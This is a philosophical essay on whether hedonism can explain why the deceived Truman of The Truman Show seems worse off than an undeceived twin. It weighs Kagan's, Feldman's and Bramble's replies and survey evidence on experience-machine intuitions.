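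Being loved, like being an uncle, need not make any difference to a person's body or mind. On Kagan's view, then, if Truman's body and mind match his twin's, the two men are equally well off, even though the twin's life goes better. A viewer who prefers the twin's life has noticed a real difference but is wrong to think it is a difference in well-being. Kagan's argument does not establish hedonism, because it allows facts about the body to matter too, but it would defend hedonism against the Truman case.

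Hawkins thinks that the premise about benefits is plausible only for some examples. Suppose a woman badly wants something to happen, and you bring it about, knowing that she will never find out. It seems odd to say that you have benefited her. But the premise is less convincing when the person knows about the good. The twin knows that his wife loves him, and it isn't odd to say that her love benefits him.

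Kagan's distinction also has a drawback, which he acknowledges: if well-being is limited in this way, it may matter less than we usually think. If you could choose either Truman's life or his twin's for your daughter, and the twin's life goes better, you would presumably choose the twin's for her sake. *Methods for Analyzing Well-Being* (2005), a post on the same blog, is sympathetic to Kagan's distinction but similarly notes that a loving observer might wish someone success in life "and not merely in their person". A hedonist who uses the distinction must therefore accept that well-being leaves out part of what people who love us want for us.

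### Giving false pleasures less weight

Fred Feldman has suggested truth-adjusted hedonism, a version of hedonism that supports the critic's judgment about Truman. Bramble's survey article describes it as the view that a pleasure taken in something true adds more to well-being than an otherwise identical pleasure taken in something false.

Suppose idealised Truman has 100 units of pleasure in his life and no pain. Forty units come from things that are as he believes them to be, such as food and swimming. The other sixty come from false beliefs, mainly that his wife loves him and his friends like him. If false pleasures count for one tenth as much as true ones, his well-being is 40 + (60 × 0.1) = 46, while his twin's is 100. If they count for a fraction *k* as much, Truman's well-being is 40 + 60*k*. Setting *k* at 1 gives simple hedonism, on which the two men are equally well off, and setting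 it at 0 makes his false pleasures worthless. One tenth is only an illustration, and the choice of *k* can change who is better off. An undeceived man with 50 units of pleasure is better off than Truman if *k* is one tenth, but worse off if *k* is one half, since Truman's well-being is then 70.

This theory avoids the Truman argument by rejecting its second step, that if hedonism is true, lives with equal pleasure and equal pain must be equally good. But it is doubtful whether a theory is still hedonism if it makes well-being depend partly on truth. Gregory defends the theory's coherence with an analogy. His phone may be the only thing that makes noise in his office, but how much noise it makes depends on other things, such as whether he gives students his number. Likewise, pleasure could be the only source of well-being even if something else determined how much each pleasure was worth.

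But Gregory also points out that hedonists who say this give up one of their main reasons for being hedonists, since a person's well-being could then change without any change in their experience. Heathwood notes in his encyclopedia entry *Hedonism* that philosophers have questioned whether Feldman's theories are genuinely hedonistic. In *Reviving Hedonism*, Fanciullo (2020) calls theories "hybrid" if the value of a good on those theories depends partly on some further property of the good. Truth-adjusted hedonism fits this description.

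Bramble, himself a hedonist, does not think that hedonists must count only amounts of pleasure. He holds that a pleasure which merely repeats earlier ones adds nothing in itself to lifetime well-being. But whether a pleasure is new to someone still depends on how it feels compared with their earlier pleasures. Truman and his twin have the same variety of pleasures, so Bramble's theory implies that they have equal well-being. Feldman's theory implies that they do not, because on his view a pleasure's value depends partly on whether it rests on a true belief, which does not depend on how anything feels. That seems a good reason to call his theory a hybrid.

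Whether Feldman's theory counts as hedonism matters less than whether it can explain Truman's loss. If truth is not good for us in itself, it is hard to see why it should make a pleasure more valuable. Gregory also distinguishes two complaints about deceived lives: that false pleasures count for less, and that things other than pleasure count for something. Feldman's theory can accommodate only the first. Suppose Truman and his twin both become depressed, and for a year neither takes any pleasure in his marriage. The twin's wife sits up with him at night because she loves him, and Truman's wife does the same because it is in the script. Since neither man gets any pleasure from his marriage that year, true or false, Feldman's theory implies that the twin gains nothing from being loved. If the twin is still better off than Truman, the theory omits something that contributes to well-being.

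### Whether actors could supply the pleasures of love

Bramble denies that the two lives could feel alike. He argues that even highly skilled actors could not give Truman the full pleasures of love and friendship. In Bramble's view, Truman is miserable in the film because he has never had contact with anyone who truly loves him, and he is drawn to Sylvia, who plays Lauren on the show, because her affection is new to him. Bramble makes a similar argument about the deceived businessman. He says that a family that did not love the businessman would be too impatient or too patient and would miss chances to comfort him, and that they could not avoid such mistakes for years.

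Bramble distinguishes having a pleasant or unpleasant experience from being aware of it, and he quotes Daniel Haybron's example of a refrigerator whose whine you have stopped noticing. When it falls silent, you realise that you have a headache and that the noise had been unpleasant. Truman might similarly lack pleasures that his twin had without noticing, and believe that he was perfectly happy. In that case a hedonist could agree that the twin was better off.

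Bramble also applies this reasoning to Nozick's machine. Since nobody inside it or running it loves the person, the machine may be unable to determine how someone who did love them would behave. He admits that a sufficiently sophisticated machine might succeed, and says that plugging in would then be best. In the survey article he raises the further problem that the missing pleasures would have to be so valuable that all the machine's other pleasures could not make up for them. The comparison between Truman and his twin avoids this problem because their other pleasures are the same, so any shortfall would make Truman worse off.

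Bramble's doubt about the machine is harder to maintain when the deceivers are human. An actress does not have to calculate how a loving wife would behave, because she has human sympathies and has probably been in love herself. Some people deceive their spouses for years. The film is also weak evidence, since Truman has other reasons to be miserable and a screenwriter made him fall for Sylvia. Still, fifty years is a long time to keep up a part. An actress who always knew how to comfort Truman might have become fond of him, and then he would not be entirely deceived. Bramble may well be right that no real cast could give Truman everything his twin gets from being loved.

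But the argument against hedonism needs only two lives that feel the same, so the actors can be imperfect if the twin's marriage feels worse too. Suppose his wife loves him but is bad at showing it. She misreads his moods and loses patience at the wrong moments, just as the actress does with Truman. Bramble argues that the pleasures of love require love, but not that love always brings those pleasures. If the twin's friends are equally awkward, the two men's experiences can match even if no actor can give Truman the pleasures of love. If the twin is still better off, hedonism is false.

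Bramble might deny that he is. He imagines a deceived man who cannot feel anything like the usual range of love's pleasures, and thinks that his family's lack of love does not make him worse off, since their love would be "wasted on him". The twin's wife does love him, though she shows it badly, and her love is harder to call wasted because he can feel those pleasures and wants her to love him.

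## What surveys of people's judgements show

Critics of hedonism expect their readers to agree that the twin is better off than idealised Truman. Surveys can test this, but nobody appears to have run one on Truman himself. The nearest evidence comes from surveys about experience machines and about a deceived man in ordinary surroundings. Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, think philosophers should not simply defer to what survey participants say. But they find it hard to see how a moral theory could do without intuitions, and if it can't, it matters whose intuitions they are and what produces them.

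### Refusing Nozick's machine

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers gave Nozick's original scenario to 79 first-year students of marketing and philosophy, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven gave their participants a shorter version, and 71% refused the machine, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Many of these people were not answering Nozick's question. About a third of the students who refused showed imaginative resistance, the psychologists' term for rejecting part of a story, for example by worrying that a machine described as perfect might break down. Weijers attributed another tenth of the refusals to overactive imagination, because these students added things the story does not contain or found the machine scary or unnatural. The second label is debatable, since the machine's artificiality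 was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing it. But even if we exclude both groups and keep every student who chose the machine, roughly three quarters of the remaining students refused.

Philosophers also fail to imagine the scenario as described. A 2018 study by Guido Löhr, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, found failures of one kind or the other in 46% of the philosophers who preferred reality and 39% of the laypeople. One philosopher, for example, gave as his reason that his girlfriend would be sad.

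Readers of the Truman case can go wrong in the same way. Someone who can't believe that an actress would keep up the part for fifty years may picture a man who half senses that something is missing. They would then be comparing a happy man with a slightly less happy one, and a hedonist would agree that the less happy man is worse off.

Hindriks and Douven also replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel much better without changing what they perceive. The share who accepted rose from 29% for the machine to 53% for the pill. The greater familiarity of pills compared with tanks and electrodes may explain some of the increase. But someone who takes the pill also keeps their real friends, which Truman doesn't have.

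### Leaving a machine you are already in

Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's question in a set of experiments in 2010. He asked participants to imagine learning from a reliable source that they had been living in an experience machine, and then to choose whether to leave it for a different life in reality. His experiments come closer than the other surveys to Truman's choice about whether to leave the set. Only 3 of 24 people chose reality when it meant life in a maximum security prison, while half chose it when it meant life as a millionaire in Monaco (Rowland 2017, *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*).

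Most people refuse to enter the machine, but many would also refuse to leave it. The usual explanation is status quo bias. If that is right, the 84% who turned down Nozick's machine may have been expressing attachment to their current lives more than a view about reality. The comparison is rough because De Brigard never tested Nozick's scenario on his own participants and his groups were small. Basil Smith objected that the reversed cases treat relationships differently from Nozick's, and his own experiments suggest that this difference may exaggerate the bias. Truman's relationships similarly give him a reason to stay, because nearly everyone he knows is on the set.

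Status quo bias can't fully explain why participants answered differently in the prison and Monaco cases, since they imagined starting in the machine in both. Rowland thinks many people value reality but value pleasure more. That fits the results, although prison also takes away freedom and company, which people may value for their own sake.

Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had most of his enjoyable experiences in the machine. Boris must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and will forget having chosen. About 55% of students said that the machine would be best for him. In an earlier version, 60% chose the machine for Boris when he had this divided past, compared with 48% when he had simply been offered a place in one. The starting point seems to make a modest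 difference.

None of this bears directly on the comparison between Truman and his twin. Boris would enjoy the machine far more than reality, so someone who thinks reality is good for him can still recommend the machine. Similarly, a critic of hedonism can prefer Truman's life to that of a miserable man with honest friends.

### Two equally happy lives

Rowland therefore changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 73 said the real life was "the best thing for Boris to do for himself". The other eight chose the machine, but seven of them had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

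This is much closer to the Truman argument, because it holds happiness constant and asks what is good for Boris. But unlike Truman, Boris would have no human company in the machine. The survey also lacked the option "it makes no difference", which a convinced hedonist would want to choose. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buscicchi regards this omission as a mistake that severely undermines the result.

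Rowland replies that participants had to explain their answers. Only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference, and most said something about reality mattering in itself. Indifferent people should also have split about evenly between the two boxes. This makes it unlikely that many participants were hedonists who lacked a box for indifference. But people who have just picked an option can usually give a reason for it, and Weijers warns that such explanations may not give the real cause of a choice. Someone who ticked "real life" only to be on the safe side might well have written that reality matters.

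### Rating a deceived man

In 2019, Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron asked participants about a man who feels cheerful and satisfied only because he does not know that his family and friends despise him. Participants rated how happy he was, or how well he was doing, before and after they learned of the deception. As Bronsteen and colleagues summarise the results, the ratings depended mostly on the man's feelings rather than on the circumstances he was unaware of. Those circumstances affected ratings of "doing well", "good life" and "enviable life" more than ratings of "happy". In two further experiments, Kneer and Haybron varied feelings and circumstances separately, and found that circumstances had a sizeable effect on the ratings but a much smaller one than feelings.

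Bronsteen and colleagues found much the same using a scenario that involved no deception. They described a painter, Richard, and varied his happiness, his success, and whether he had wanted to be a painter. They asked, "How well did Richard's life go for him?" All three factors affected the answers, but happiness was especially important.

Nine people in ten choose reality for Boris, yet a secret betrayal has little effect on the ratings of a happy man. Both results make sense if people think that the loss is real but small. Suppose everyone puts the twin's well-being at 100, Truman's at 90, and that of a miserable man with loyal friends at 20. If they have to choose between Truman's life and the twin's, they will all pick the twin's. If they rate the lives separately, Truman will come out close to the twin and far above the miserable man. A forced choice shows which life people think is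 better, but not how much better. The Truman argument needs only a small difference, so the ratings are compatible with it. They are harder to reconcile with Law's judgement that the undeceived life is "far better".

An average can also hide disagreement. If a quarter of people thought Truman lost 40 units and everyone else thought he lost nothing, his average would still be 90. But then those who saw no difference should have split evenly between the two boxes, and only about 63% of people would have picked the twin. Rowland's result of 90% suggests that more than a quarter of people believed Truman lost something, unless many had another reason to pick reality.

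People seem to disagree about whether facts a person never learns can affect his welfare, at least in smaller matters. *What You Don't Know May Hurt You* (Arrieta Zefferino) reports an experiment in which participants made choices on someone else's behalf. Of these participants, 42% treated that person's welfare as independent of his beliefs, 22% as dependent on his beliefs alone, and 29% as dependent on both. *Red or Blue Pill?* (Arrieta and Bolte 2023) sets out the design of what appears to be the same experiment. A man called Alex wants two economics books with genuine handwritten notes from their authors, and would like them less if the notes were fake. Participants decide how much of his surprise bonus he should lose to get the genuine ones, including when he will never find out which he has. Some participants may have been respecting Alex's wishes rather than judging his welfare, and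 a signed book is a much smaller matter than a marriage.

### Whether readers can forget what they know

A hedonist can accept that most people think Truman is worse off and still offer a debunking explanation, one that explains why they think so without giving us a reason to agree. One such explanation is that readers know about the deception and Truman doesn't. Weijers (2017), in *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?*, argues that our intuitions cannot "unknow" it. The betrayals we have experience of are those that were discovered, and they usually ended badly. When we read about a betrayal that is never discovered, we may react as though it will be.

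There is good evidence that people struggle to ignore what they know. In what economists call the "curse of knowledge", people who know a company's actual earnings cannot fully disregard them when predicting what less informed people guessed. But Kneer and Haybron's ratings count against a simple version of this explanation. If readers were imagining the deceived man's future misery, or unease he never admits to, they should have rated him as less happy. In their later paper, *The Folk Concept of the Good Life*, Kneer and Haybron recall that judgements of happiness tended to depend only on the man's psychology, while judgements of whether he was "doing well" also depended on whether he was deceived. So at least some readers seem to have accepted that he was happy and still thought he was doing less well. Their own discomfort might have affected one rating and not the other, but that would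 need further explanation.

### Whether readers are condemning the cast

Another possible explanation is anger at the people who deceive Truman. In *The Folk Concept of the Good Life*, Kneer and Haybron tested whether moral judgements affect ratings of well-being. In one of their three scenarios, participants compared a cheerful slave owner in the early 1800s with an equally cheerful doctor. Across the scenarios, roughly three quarters of the 283 participants thought the wrongdoer was as happy as the other man and doing as well. Most of them still denied that his life was as good.

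The result suggests that a survey asking whether Truman had "a good life" may pick up moral judgements that have nothing to do with his well-being. It also suggests that most people can keep moral disapproval out of a judgement about how someone is doing. But in these cases people disapprove of the person whose life they are rating, whereas in Truman's case they disapprove of what others do to him. People may readily admit that a slave owner is doing well but find it much harder to say the same of someone whose whole town is lying to him.

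Rowland's version of the Boris case is more helpful because Boris chooses his own future, so nobody wrongs him by putting him in the machine. Participants still overwhelmingly chose reality. Disapproval of deceivers can't explain that result, though it could still make Truman's loss look bigger than it is.

Silverstein instead traces the preference for reality to pleasure itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that pleasure determines how all our desires form, so even a desire that seems to conflict with hedonism has a hedonistic source. In Truman's case, this would mean that we learned to want sincere friends because insincere ones tend to let us down, and that we keep this desire even when a story's insincere friends never do.

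The article objects that Silverstein's argument depends on psychological hedonism, and that people who turn down a blissful machine seem to be counterexamples. Silverstein has to say that they refuse because of an unconscious desire for pleasure. The weaker claim that some people refuse because the thought of plugging in upsets them is more plausible, but it doesn't apply to comparing Truman with his twin, since nobody making that comparison has to plug in. And if a history of pleasant and unpleasant experiences discredits our judgement that sincerity is good for us, it is not obvious why it wouldn't also discredit our judgement that pleasure is.

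### Taking reality because it is free

Weijers objects to comparisons between equally pleasant lives because one of the lives offers reality without any loss of pleasure, so anyone who isn't completely certain that reality is worthless should choose that life. He calls this the freebie problem.

Suppose you are 80% sure that hedonism is true, and you think that if it is false, reality adds 10 units to a life otherwise worth 100. The deceived life is worth 100 either way, while the real life has an expected value of (0.8 × 100) + (0.2 × 110) = 102, so you choose the real life. You would choose it even if you were 99% sure of hedonism, because its expected value would still be 100.1. If everyone in a survey reasoned this way, they would all choose the real life while thinking that hedonism is probably true.

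Buscicchi compares this to asking a friend whether they would prefer a house or a house with health insurance. Almost anyone would choose the house with insurance, but that tells you very little about how much they value the insurance. You would have to offer them a bigger house without insurance to find that out.

This is a serious problem for Rowland's survey, because its participants had to say what Boris should choose. It is less clear that it affects the Truman argument, which rests on the judgement that one life *is* better. Choosing an option because it might be better is not the same as judging that it is better. If you were 80% confident in hedonism and someone asked whether Truman and his twin were equally well off, you ought to say that they probably were. Similarly, if you had to choose whether Heathwood's coma patient, Giles, had a bruised kidney during his last two days, you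 would spare him the bruise, just in case. But you could still agree with Heathwood that Giles is no better off without it. So a critic who finds it clear that Truman *is* worse off is doing more than choosing a possible benefit with no downside.

Buscicchi says he is arguing only that reality was the rational choice, not trying to explain why 90% of Rowland's participants chose it. To debunk their answers, a hedonist would need evidence that the participants were hedging, but their written explanations mostly suggest that they weren't.

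Buscicchi also argues that the same method would refute every theory of well-being. John Finnis's list of goods includes knowledge, friendship and religion, but not pleasure. A life with all of Finnis's goods and pleasure too seems better than a life with only his goods, so by this method his list must be incomplete. Buscicchi says that repeating this process might lead us to conclude that everything is good in itself. But that would follow only if every addition seemed to be an improvement, and the Giles case suggests that some do not. If people judge that Finnis's goods are better with pleasure than without it, that seems to be a reason to add pleasure to the list.

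### Versions of Truman that would separate the explanations

A survey about Truman could ask how well each man's life went for him and let participants answer "equally well". This would supply the missing answer option and make participants less tempted to hedge. Researchers could then vary the story to test the remaining explanations.

One variation makes the deceivers kind. Weijers describes Jenny, an atheist who loves discussing the case against religion with her husband, Fred. Fred secretly becomes a believer but keeps up the conversations for her sake, and his new faith makes him a more attentive husband. Jenny never finds out and is happier than she would otherwise have been. Weijers asks whether her life is better than that of a less happy Jenny whose husband has no such secret. He gives no survey results, and the case changes too much at once to show why people judge it as they do,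 since the deception concerns one subject, it makes Jenny happier, and Fred really loves her.

A version of the case in which Truman is deceived out of kindness should keep his pleasure equal to his twin's. Suppose that a disaster kills everyone in his town when he is a baby, and a charity rebuilds the town and staffs it with actors so that he can have a normal childhood, with no cameras or audience. If people judged this Truman to be nearly as well off as his twin, their original verdict was probably due largely to disapproval of the cast. The actors would have to do their duty without becoming fond of him, because their affection would give him back some of what he had lost.

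Another version removes the deceivers. A baby survives a shipwreck and grows up in an abandoned theme park, where lifelike mechanical townspeople look after him and keep running until he dies. Nobody has lied to him or profited from him. If readers judged him worse off than his twin, their judgement could not come from anger at anyone, though they would still know something he did not.

A test for the freebie problem would give the twin slightly less pleasure than Truman, for example by adding a bad knee that reduces his lifetime total by 5 units. For the person who is 80% sure of hedonism, the expected value of the twin's life is now (0.8 × 95) + (0.2 × 105) = 97, which is less than Truman's 100, so they should choose Truman's life. In general, someone who is hedging should choose the real life only if the pleasure lost is less than the chance that hedonism is false multiplied by what reality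 would then be worth. With reality worth 10 units, that limit is 2 units for someone 80% sure of hedonism and half a unit for someone 95% sure. If most people still chose the twin's life, they would have to be less confident of hedonism than this, or think that reality might be worth a good deal more than 10 units. But if they switched to Truman's life, that wouldn't show they were hedonists, because someone who was certain that real love and friendship were worth 4 units would also switch.
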